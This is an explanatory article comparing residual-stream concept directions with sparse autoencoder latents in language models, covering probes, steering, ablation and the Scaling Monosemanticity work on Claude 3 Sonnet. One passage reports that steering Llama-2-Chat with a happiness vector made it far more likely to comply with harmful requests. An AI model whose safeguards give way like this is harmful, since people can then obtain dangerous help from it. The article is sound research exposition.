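# Finding interpretable concepts in language models: residual activations and sparse autoencoder latents compared

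## What residual activations and sparse autoencoder latents are

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes the next word from them. The model learns how to produce these numbers during training, without anyone assigning them meanings, and a person who looks at them directly sees nothing recognisable. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the numbers represent. Much of it looks for concepts that a person could name, such as French text or a frightened character.

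Researchers mostly look for concepts in a language model in two ways. They can collect texts that contain a concept and texts that do not, record the model's internal activity on both, and compute the direction that separates the two sets of recordings. Or they can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the model's activity without labels, then examine what each of its units responds to. Its units are latents, which many papers call features.

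### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. The vector starts as an embedding that the model looks up for that token, and each layer then adds its output to it. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, while MLP layers process each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The stream's value at one token and one layer is a residual activation, a list of a few hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

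Each layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its output through another. Rotating the whole stream, and the matrices that connect to it in the same way, would therefore leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In the paper's terms, the stream has no privileged basis, so there is no particular reason to expect any single number in a residual activation to have a meaning of its own. The paper's experiments used toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, but similar structure appears in trained models. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them from there. One such subspace in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has three dimensions.

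To find a concept in the residual stream, researchers first have to choose a layer and a token. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose theirs by experiment when they looked for the difference between true and false statements in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They ran a model on a true sentence about Toronto being in Canada and copied one residual activation at a time into a run on the same sentence with Chicago. Then they measured how far each copy moved the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Activations at the end of the statement and at its closing punctuation mark affected the output considerably, and for the 13-billion-parameter model they chose layer 15 at the punctuation mark.

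### Concepts as directions, and superposition

If single coordinates mean nothing in particular, the natural next candidate is a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, split this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, into two claims. An activation is a combination of features that a person could understand separately, and each feature has its own direction. With concepts present at strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, and directions d₁, d₂ and so on, the activation is

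x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Only this last step has to be linear. The computation that determines the strength of "joy" from the text can be as complicated as the model allows. The best-known evidence for linear storage comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The architecture also supports the idea, because a layer begins with a linear map and so can read a linearly stored concept in one step. Linear storage is expected to be widespread, but this is a hypothesis.

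A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model that uses these directions can store far more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, the readings along neighbouring directions also change slightly. If each concept is rare, neighbours seldom occur together and interference stays low. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows this tradeoff in small networks that compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of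 the time, it stored four in opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five in a pentagon. The paper says it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Superposition would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. An MLP layer's activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the layer a natural set of axes, one per neuron. In image models, some neurons respond cleanly to curves. In language models, clean neurons seem to be rare, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as one would expect if a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons. The need for superposition is at least as great in the residual stream. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues count a hundred earlier neurons for every stream dimension.

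### Directions from labelled activations

The simplest way to find a concept direction is to average. Difference-in-means is

v = (mean of x over examples with the concept) − (mean of x over examples without it)

and involves no training. A linear probe has the same shape but learns its weights. It computes a probability, p = σ(w·x + b), where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and an optimiser adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. This is ordinary logistic regression, and the learned w serves as the concept direction. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) sets out a way to check whether a linear form is enough. It puts a logistic probe beside a small neural network with 128 hidden units at the same layer. If the network classifies much better, no single direction captures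 the whole signal.

Logistic regression and difference-in-means can give different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark explain this with a case in which another feature varies independently of truth, but its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression separates the classes better by turning its direction, w, to avoid interference from the other feature. Difference-in-means does not turn, because the other feature is equally common in both classes and cancels in the subtraction. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) draws the same distinction between the direction in which a concept moves the activations and the direction perpendicular to the best boundary between classes. Marks and Tegmark also prove that, in an idealised case with unlimited data and equally spread classes, the logistic direction is the difference-in-means direction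 multiplied by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which corrects for features that vary together.

A result from the research group EleutherAI gives a theoretical reason to prefer the uncorrected difference-in-means direction for changing a model's behaviour. The result allows for labels that are noisy or don't quite match the concept inside the model. It assumes only that the best linear reading of the model's own concept predicts the labels better than a constant guess. Any such reading must increase along the difference-in-means direction, but a step in any other direction could, in the worst case, decrease it.

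This procedure requires a list of concepts and a set of examples for each, so it cannot find a concept that nobody thought to label.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE takes an activation x, computes a long list of latents f, and tries to rebuild the activation from them:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

E and b are the weights and bias of the encoder, D and c those of the decoder. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, apply this form to residual activations in order to find latents for particular languages. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent, so the output is f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … plus a constant, which is the linear representation hypothesis turned into a network. The number of latents, the dictionary width, is usually several times the number of dimensions or more. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the SAE, so as to minimise

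|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

over a large collection of activations. The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, the part of x that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second is a sparsity penalty. Without it, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could rebuild the same activation in endlessly many ways, and most of them would mean nothing. The penalty pushes the SAE towards explanations with few active latents, on the assumption that few concepts are present in any one place. (TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest latents. JumpReLU SAEs set a latent to zero below a learned threshold.)

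In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used an SAE to extract interpretable latents from the neuron activations of a one-layer transformer. Anthropic, which published the work, reports that a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, describes SAEs for the residual stream as well as for MLP and attention outputs. On average, its latents scored higher on an automatic measure of interpretability than neurons or the results of other decompositions.

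Most of the SAEs that researchers have since compared with concept directions take residual activations as input. Both methods therefore start from the same vectors, which makes "activations against SAEs" a slightly misleading name for the choice. Difference-in-means and probes use labels from the start to find one direction, whereas an SAE first learns a dictionary of latents, and someone has to work out afterwards what they represent.

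Another language model is usually used to describe what each latent responds to. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) apply a typical method to an SAE on the MLPs of the small model SmolLM2. They ran 1.7 million sentences through it and kept, for each of 36,864 latents, the 16 passages that activated it most. They then marked the activating token in each passage and asked GPT5-mini for a short description of the latent. It described one latent as a detector of instruction words in software manuals, especially "click". Another description covers file extensions and abbreviations, and also the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", which suggests either that the latent mixes several things or that GPT5-mini had trouble finding what the passages had in common.

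Such a label is a guess based on the latent's strongest activations, and it gives little information about what the latent does at weaker ones. Picking a latent by hand can also mislead. Wong and colleagues looked for latents that were active on every sample of text in a given language, and found that nearly all of them were also active on random strings of tokens. These latents responded to punctuation, whitespace and the like. Removing them left fewer than five latents per language. It is also unclear whether even a well-labelled latent corresponds to a unit the model itself uses. An update in Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal of Anthropic's interpretability researchers, left open whether SAE features are more than a useful abstraction.

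### Three concepts in two dimensions

A small made-up example shows how each method can go wrong. In it, a two-dimensional residual stream stores three concepts 120 degrees apart: joy at (1, 0), exclamation at (−0.5, 0.866) and a third concept at (−0.5, −0.866). Elhage, Hume and colleagues note that this triangle is the best layout for three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions.

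A researcher collects labelled texts to find the direction for joy. Every positive example has joy at strength 2, and half also have exclamation at strength 1, because cheerful writers often use exclamation marks. The negatives have neither. The positive activations lie at (2, 0) and (1.5, 0.866) and the negatives at (0, 0), so difference-in-means gives (1.75, 0.433), which is about 14 degrees off the joy direction. This vector is the sum of joy at strength 2 and exclamation at strength 0.5, their average strengths in the positive texts, so steering a model with it would presumably produce some extra exclamation marks.

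Better data fixes this. If half of the negative examples also have the exclamation feature, their mean moves to (−0.25, 0.433) and the difference between the means becomes (2, 0), which points exactly along the joy direction. Marks and Tegmark describe this situation, in which the second feature is independent of the label.

A logistic probe does not benefit from the better data. When a line can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression without regularisation converges on the direction with the widest margin, which for both versions of the dataset is (0.866, 0.5), 30 degrees off joy. This direction is an excellent classifier, and because it is at right angles to exclamation, exclamation marks do not affect its score. But *adding* it to an activation also adds exclamation at half the strength of joy, twice the proportion that the tilted difference-in-means adds.

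Now suppose an SAE has learned exactly the right three decoder directions, and its encoder uses the same directions (tied weights) and no bias. Each latent's value is then the dot product of the activation with that latent's direction, with negative values set to zero.

| Concepts in the activation | Activation | Joy latent | Exclamation latent | Third latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
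| Joy 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| Exclamation 1 | (−0.5, 0.866) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (−0.5, 0.866) |
| Joy 2, exclamation 1 | (1.5, 0.866) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | (1.5, 0) |

When only joy is active, the SAE recovers it correctly. The other two dot products are −1, and the ReLU sets them to zero. Elhage, Hume and colleagues observe that negative interference does no harm as long as only one feature is active. But when joy and exclamation are both active, each lowers the other's reading. Exclamation falls from 1 to 0, and joy falls from 2 to 1.5. The SAE therefore outputs only joy, at 1.5, and leaves a reconstruction error of (0, 0.866).

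The error is in the encoder, since the decoder could have rebuilt this activation perfectly from joy 2 plus exclamation 1. Encoder weights of (1, 0.577) for joy and (0, 1.155) for exclamation would give the correct values for all three rows of the table. But with these weights, the joy latent would be 1 when joy is 2 and the third concept is 1, which is a larger error than before. More careful labelling would not help, because the SAE was trained without labels. The error comes from packing three concepts into two dimensions and trying to separate them in one step.

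### Detection, steering and ablation

Researchers judge a direction or a latent by three tests, and results on one do not carry over reliably to the others.

A detection test measures how well a direction or latent separates texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, scores a text by taking the dot product of each activation with the concept direction, or the latent's value for an SAE, and keeping the highest result. A common summary is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A high AUROC shows that the information is linearly present, but not that the model uses it or that the direction represents the concept in general. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained truthfulness probes on several question-answering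 datasets, tested each on the others, and concluded that the tasks occupy orthogonal subspaces. Marks and Tegmark had found much better transfer. In the larger models, their probes trained on number comparisons were over 95 percent accurate on Spanish vocabulary. But their statements were short, simple and built from templates, so I would give more weight to the question-answering results when predicting how a probe will perform in practice.

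In a steering test, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction v to the residual activations x while the model runs, giving x + αv, and looks at the output. For an SAE, v is the latent's decoder direction. Steering provides causal evidence, which detection cannot, and directions that detect a concept about equally well can differ greatly in their effect on the output. Marks and Tegmark took directions from true and false statements about cities and used them to change whether LLaMA-2-13B judged statements about Spanish vocabulary to be true. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The logistic direction scored 0.13 and the difference-in-means direction 0.77, although the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, and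 in the opposite experiment, from true to false, the logistic direction had the larger effect.

Successful steering doesn't show which concept the direction represents. Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference-in-means direction from text unrelated to truth, in which the last token was either likely or unlikely. It scored 0.70 in the smaller model, even though probes trained on that text did worse than chance at telling true from false on some datasets. They suspect this is because the likely Spanish statements are almost the same as the true ones. Steering also doesn't show that the model relies on the direction when nothing is added to its activations.

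Ablation comes closer to answering that question. The experimenter removes the direction from the activations, replacing x with x − (u·x)u, where u is the direction scaled to length 1, and checks what the model can no longer do. Wong and colleagues removed the top two latents for a language at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's prediction error rose substantially on text in that language and hardly at all on other languages, which is good evidence that the model had been using those latents. Removing the English latents, however, changed almost nothing. Since the model can still write English, Wong and colleagues' interpretation is probably right that English is spread over many latents and the method found only a few. When several latents may represent a concept, a null result from ablation is ambiguous, because the model may have been using the removed latents along with others.

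For a concept with two values, EleutherAI reports that neutralising the difference-in-means direction is both necessary and sufficient to erase everything a linear probe could read. Information encoded nonlinearly may survive. Superposition also means that removing a direction rarely removes only one concept. In the two-dimensional example, removing the joy direction from an activation that contains only exclamation lowers the exclamation reading from 1 to 0.75, so removing joy could make a model worse at handling exclamation marks.

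## A sentiment direction found from labelled activations

In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next token in reviews and found that one of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues instead looked for sentiment as a direction in the residual stream. They used GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, but the study is still worth following closely because it tested the same direction by detection, steering and ablation.

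The researchers mostly used one-line film reviews made from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb were either both positive or both negative. They used 55 of the 85 adjectives to find the direction and the other 30 to test it. They fitted the direction only to residual activations at the adjective, so they could also test whether it worked on verbs.

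### Five methods and one approximate direction

They computed the direction in five ways, including difference-in-means and the weights of a logistic probe. Two of the other methods don't use the labels. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters and takes the line between their centres, while principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the activations vary most. Both can find sentiment here because the template leaves little else to vary. In ordinary text, the largest variation might well be something else, such as topic.

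The fifth method, distributed alignment search (DAS), also uses the model's output. It replaces each activation's component along a candidate direction with the value from a review of the opposite sentiment. It then measures how far the prediction shifts, for example from "great" towards "terrible", and adjusts the direction by gradient descent to maximize this shift.

Tigges and colleagues compared the directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosines and token accuracies below come from the first layer of GPT-2 small. The last two columns come from Pythia-1.4B. They give the share of predictions that flipped when the researchers swapped the component along each direction, at the best layer for that direction.

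| Method | Cosine with difference-in-means | Accuracy on web-text tokens | Template reviews flipped | Real reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 1.00 | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic probe | 0.99 | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| PCA | 0.95 | 81% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| K-means | 0.83 | 78% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| DAS | 0.87 | 86% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Random direction | 0.005 | – | 0% | 0.6% |

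Tigges and colleagues call the five results noisy approximations of a single direction. This slightly overstates the similarity of the least similar pair, k-means and DAS, whose cosine of 0.73 means an angle of about 43 degrees. But in a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions would almost never be that close.

To measure token accuracy, the researchers scored tokens from a large collection of web text, kept the top and bottom 0.1 percent, and asked GPT-4 whether each was positive, negative or neutral in context. They checked GPT-4's answers only cursorily. A separate test on 27 negated phrases suggests that the direction tracks more than the usual tone of single words. In "Don't doubt it", the reading at "doubt" changes from negative to positive in later layers. This change occurred in 78 percent of the examples with the PCA direction and in all of them with the logistic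 direction.

### Swapping and removing the direction

The flips in the table come from directional patching. For an activation x, the activation y at the same place in a review of opposite sentiment, and a direction u of length 1, the patched activation is

x′ = x + (u·y − u·x)u

The part of the activation orthogonal to u does not change. Patching uses a value that occurred on another text, whereas steering can push an activation to a strength that the model never produces by itself, so a positive result from patching is easier to trust.

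The real reviews came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews with human labels. The researchers paired phrases of opposite sentiment and equal length, using only phrases that Pythia-1.4B already classified correctly, which gave 460 pairs. DAS flipped about three times as many predictions as difference-in-means did. DAS has an advantage because its training objective is nearly the same as the patching test, but it was not trained on the treebank. With two or three dimensions instead of one, DAS flipped a smaller share of predictions on the treebank, 49.0 and 39.4 percent respectively. This is fairly good evidence that one direction was enough for what carried over from the template to the reviews.

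The ablation test used Pythia-2.8B and treebank reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy above chance. The logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, shrank by 71 percent. Removing random directions changed each measure by less than 1 percent.

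### Sentiment gathered at punctuation

The study's less expected result was that GPT-2 small stores some sentiment information at a neutral word. The researchers traced the film-review task to nine attention heads, the units of an attention layer that copy information between tokens. Some heads read the adjective and verb directly when the model was about to answer. Others first copied the sentiment to the second "movie" in the prompt, and later heads read it from there. Tigges and colleagues call this pattern the summarization motif.

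Pythia-2.8B also stored information about sentiment at punctuation. In one set of prompts, John hates parties, Mary loves them, and the model has to predict whether one of the two feels "excited" or "nervous" about an invitation. The researchers patched in values from stories with the preferences reversed, and kept the attention patterns fixed so that the model could not attend to other tokens instead. Patching only the commas after the two preferences reduced the logit difference between the two answers by 37 percent, patching only the words before the commas reduced it by 38 percent, and patching both reduced it by 75 percent.

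The summaries mattered more when the preference was farther from the rest of the story. When the story continued immediately after the period that ended the preference, patching the periods had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text in between, it had 1.15 times the effect.

Removing the sentiment direction at the commas alone reduced accuracy on the treebank reviews by 18 points, nearly half of the 38-point drop from removing it everywhere. The commas' share was smaller when measured by logit difference, which fell by 18 percent with removal at the commas and 71 percent with removal everywhere, or about a quarter. Replacing each comma's whole activation with that of an average comma reduced accuracy by 19 points, hardly more than removing the one direction, so nearly everything at the commas that was useful for this task lay along the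 sentiment direction.

The best token for extracting a concept direction may therefore be some distance from the words that express the concept. Marks and Tegmark likewise read truth from activations at the closing punctuation mark. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025), a probing study of Llama models, found that sentiment was most concentrated in the middle layers and that the last token was not consistently the most informative.

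### What one direction leaves out

Tigges and colleagues were unsure whether they had found a universal sentiment direction or only the main component of several narrower ones. They also could not tell whether the model has one axis from negative to positive or a separate direction for each. They found another direction for emotionally loaded words of either kind. If x is that direction and y is the sentiment direction, then x + y represents positive sentiment and x − y represents negative sentiment, so the same activations can be described using either x and y or separate positive and negative directions.

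A single sentiment direction describes the average difference between positive and negative texts well, but it describes the difference within individual pairs poorly. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) described 221 events in matching positive and negative versions, each written in four tones and for four audiences, and took the difference between the two activations in every pair. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference for a tone or audience had a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975 with the shared sentiment direction. But for a typical individual pair, that direction accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the squared length of the difference. The averages align more closely because averaging over many events cancels what is particular to each. Du and colleagues could also predict tone and audience from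 the remainder at better than chance levels, so it was not just noise. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that sentiment vectors carry over between settings but are only approximately linear.

### Other ways of computing a direction, 2022 to 2024

A method from the year before needs no truth labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each question into two statements, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". After subtracting the average activation of each group, so that the answer word itself gives nothing away, it trains a linear probe to assign the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The probe minimises

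(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement. Swapping true and false throughout gives the same loss, so someone still has to work out which end of the direction means "true". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) discusses a deeper problem, which is that the most prominent feature left after the subtraction need not be knowledge. Any property that takes opposite values in the two statements could satisfy the loss just as well.

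Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, proposed a general method for finding concepts, linear artificial tomography (LAT). They put each example text into a prompt that asks how much of the concept the text contains, and record the activation at the last token. They then take differences between pairs of examples and use the first principal component of those differences as the "reading vector". For a behaviour such as honesty, they pair prompts that call for it with prompts that do not, and reverse the sign of every second difference. Without this reversal, PCA would remove whatever the differences have in common, because it starts by subtracting their average. Typically, 5 to 128 examples are enough.

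TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Using a truthfulness vector to choose answers gave an average accuracy of 57 to 61 percent across three sizes of Llama-2-Chat, depending on the example texts used to find the vector. Choosing the answer that the model rated most likely gave 32 percent.

The same paper contains a short experiment on emotion. GPT-4 wrote more than 1,200 brief scenarios meant to evoke happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise or disgust without naming the emotion. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat, the activations for these scenarios separated into six clusters over successive layers. Zou and colleagues extracted a LAT vector for each emotion, and adding one during a conversation shifted the model's tone toward that emotion. Adding happiness also made the model far more likely to comply with harmful requests, while adding sadness did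 not. That comparison covers only two emotions, so it cannot show whether the effect comes from happiness specifically or from positive sentiment in general. The later work on 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers a much wider range of emotions.

Activation addition is even simpler. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's at a chosen layer. They used the difference to steer the model on a new prompt, which worked best at middle layers. Tigges and colleagues applied the same steering step to their sentiment direction. As they steered more strongly in the negative direction, GPT-2 small continued a very positive film review in increasingly negative terms.

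With only one pair of prompts, every accidental difference between them ends up in the vector. Rimsky and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of varied pairs and added the result at every token after the user's prompt. The average of the pairwise differences equals the difference between the two means, so contrastive activation addition is difference-in-means applied to matched data. Pairing helps by making the two sets of examples balanced in everything that the members of each pair share. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies a limit of the method, which adds the same amount whether or not the model already shows the behaviour, so the final strength depends on the context as well as on the amount added.

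Averaging has become the usual choice in later work. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applies contrastive activation addition to models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Persona vectors are also differences between mean activations, and are then used for steering.

### Information that the model may not use

A probe learns its weights from the researcher's labels, so it can detect sentiment perfectly along a direction that later layers never use. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) connects this objection to two earlier lines of work. Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy came from its own capacity to learn. Elazar and colleagues removed the information a probe had found and checked whether the model's behaviour changed.

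Zou and colleagues add a fourth test to detection, steering and ablation, which is to remove the concept completely and then put back only the direction to see whether the ability returns. Few studies run this test. Zou and colleagues mostly report detection and steering experiments, whereas the sentiment study also includes ablation.

Khan and colleagues found that directions can detect sentiment well even when removing them has little effect on a model's accuracy. They computed difference-in-means directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Probes given only the eight emotion readings classified tweets as positive or negative with 89 and 91 percent accuracy. But removing the space spanned by these directions lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing a random space did. On film reviews, the extra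 loss was below 0.7 points and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Khan and colleagues used a stricter random control than the sentiment study did. A random direction usually carries very little of an activation, so removing it disturbs the model less than removing a prominent one. They therefore scaled the emotion removal in each text so that both changes had the same size. This prevents a large effect from merely reflecting damage to the model, but it can leave part of the emotion component in place. They also intervened at one layer, whereas Tigges and colleagues removed sentiment at every layer, and they derived their directions from emotion labels rather than from the model's own sentiment predictions. The small loss therefore doesn't contradict the 38-point drop in Pythia, but it does mean that a probe's 90 percent accuracy is weak evidence of how much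 the model depends on the directions the probe uses.

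## Sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In all the sentiment studies, the researchers chose a concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders don't require this, but the two 2023 papers that used them, by Bricken and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues, studied only small language models. Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer transformer, and the latents they found reflected its limited capabilities. Some responded to Arabic script or to DNA sequences. Others were active where the model was predicting a broad kind of common noun, such as a biology noun after "the". Cunningham and colleagues used SAEs with tied weights, like the one in the two-dimensional example above. Neither paper showed whether the method would work on models as large as those sold commercially. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a test of this in 2024.

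### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. They used residual activations from the model's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Training on the residual stream took less compute than training on an MLP layer, and an SAE can find a concept there even if several earlier layers each contribute part of it. The training data was text similar to Sonnet's own pretraining data, with no images and no conversations in the format that Sonnet's users see.

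The SAEs have the standard ReLU form, with a small change to the sparsity penalty. If dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i and |dᵢ| its length, training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

If the penalty didn't include the lengths of the decoder directions, training could reduce it by shrinking every latent's value and lengthening every decoder direction to match, without changing the reconstruction.

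The three dictionaries differ greatly in width, but less in the number of live latents. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Dead | Working latents, approximately | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

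The last column shows what Templeton and colleagues call feature splitting. The smallest SAE has one latent for San Francisco, and the wider ones replace it with several narrower latents that point in similar directions. Wider SAEs can also contain new concepts, such as the group of earthquake latents in the two larger SAEs, which has no similar latents nearby in the smallest. Which latents an SAE has for San Francisco therefore depends partly on the width chosen before training.

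In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations. It is hard to say whether this is good, because Templeton and colleagues had no direct measure of an SAE's quality. They used the training loss instead, which fell roughly as a power law as they used more compute. SAEs with low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that this loss was the best thing to minimise.

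### How specific the latents are

Templeton and colleagues examined four latents in detail, one each for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For each latent, they collected about 1,000 activations and asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, to rate how well the text matched the proposed description. A rating of 0 meant the description was irrelevant to the whole passage, and 3 meant it cleanly identified the text that activated the latent. They also checked some of the ratings by hand.

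The strongest activations all matched the descriptions well, but the weaker ones less so. At high values, the bridge latent responded almost only to references to the Golden Gate Bridge. At lower values, it also responded to other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. The transit latent responded weakly to text such as instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. A weak activation might represent a loosely related idea or low confidence that the concept is present. It might also come from interference between directions or from a slightly wrong description.

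These ratings measure how often the concept is present when the latent is active. They don't cover the reverse, how often the latent is active when the concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues found harder to measure. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. This is good evidence that the latent represents the bridge and not just its English name, but it is only one latent, and its meaning is unusually clear.

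The four latents were chosen because they were easy to describe, so a comparison on random latents is a better test of the dictionary as a whole. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random SAE latents and 100 random MLP neurons, then used each explanation to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the latents. The SAE also did more than rediscover existing neurons, since for 82 percent of the latents tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. However, neurons are a weak baseline because researchers already knew that most of them respond to several unrelated things.

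### Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent

To steer Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error. They set one latent in the reconstruction to a fixed value c, left the error alone, and passed the sum on to the next layer. Everything except the chosen latent cancels, so the new activation is

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

Clamping is therefore ordinary steering along a decoder direction, except that the amount added depends on the latent's current value. Keeping the reconstruction error preserves the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and losing that part would harm the model's performance.

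Clamping the bridge latent to 10 times its highest observed value made Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Most of the interesting effects required values outside the natural range. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because they changed one latent at a time, when several related latents would normally be active together. Clamping a latent to around 100 times its maximum usually made the model produce nonsense, such as the same token over and over. Results at such extreme values are weak evidence of what the latent does in normal use.

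A latent for errors in code gives somewhat better evidence, because its effects match its description both when it is raised and when it is made negative. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs. When the researchers clamped it to 3 times its maximum, Sonnet responded to correct code with an invented error message. Clamping it to −5 times its maximum made Sonnet respond to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the bug. The encoder never produces negative values, so a negative clamp subtracts the decoder direction.

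### Sadness, flattery and deception

In the paper's one worked example on emotion, Sonnet had to complete a short text in which John says he wants to be alone and which ends with "John feels". Templeton and colleagues set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much this lowered the score of "sad" relative to "happy". The two latents with the largest effects were one for wanting to be alone, active from the word "alone" onwards, and one for sadness, active on "John feels". In other text, the passages that activate the sadness latent most strongly include ones about crying, grief and mourning. Sonnet had apparently inferred John's feeling by the middle layer, before producing the word for it.

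The latents with the strongest activations were less informative. Apart from those that responded to the start of the text, the second and third strongest were for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone". To find the important ones without removing every latent separately, the researchers computed attributions. If g is the gradient of the difference between the two words' scores with respect to the activation x, the attribution of latent i is

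fᵢ(g·dᵢ)

which estimates the effect of the latent from its current value and direction. On the prompt about John and a factual prompt about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, attributions had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured effects of removing latents. Activation strength had a correlation of only 0.12.

The factual prompt asked for the capital of the state where Bryant played. Removing the latents for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers had the largest effects on the answer, but the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active. Templeton and colleagues call this example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps. Even so, the gap between 0.81 and 0.12 is a reason not to choose latents by how strongly they activate.

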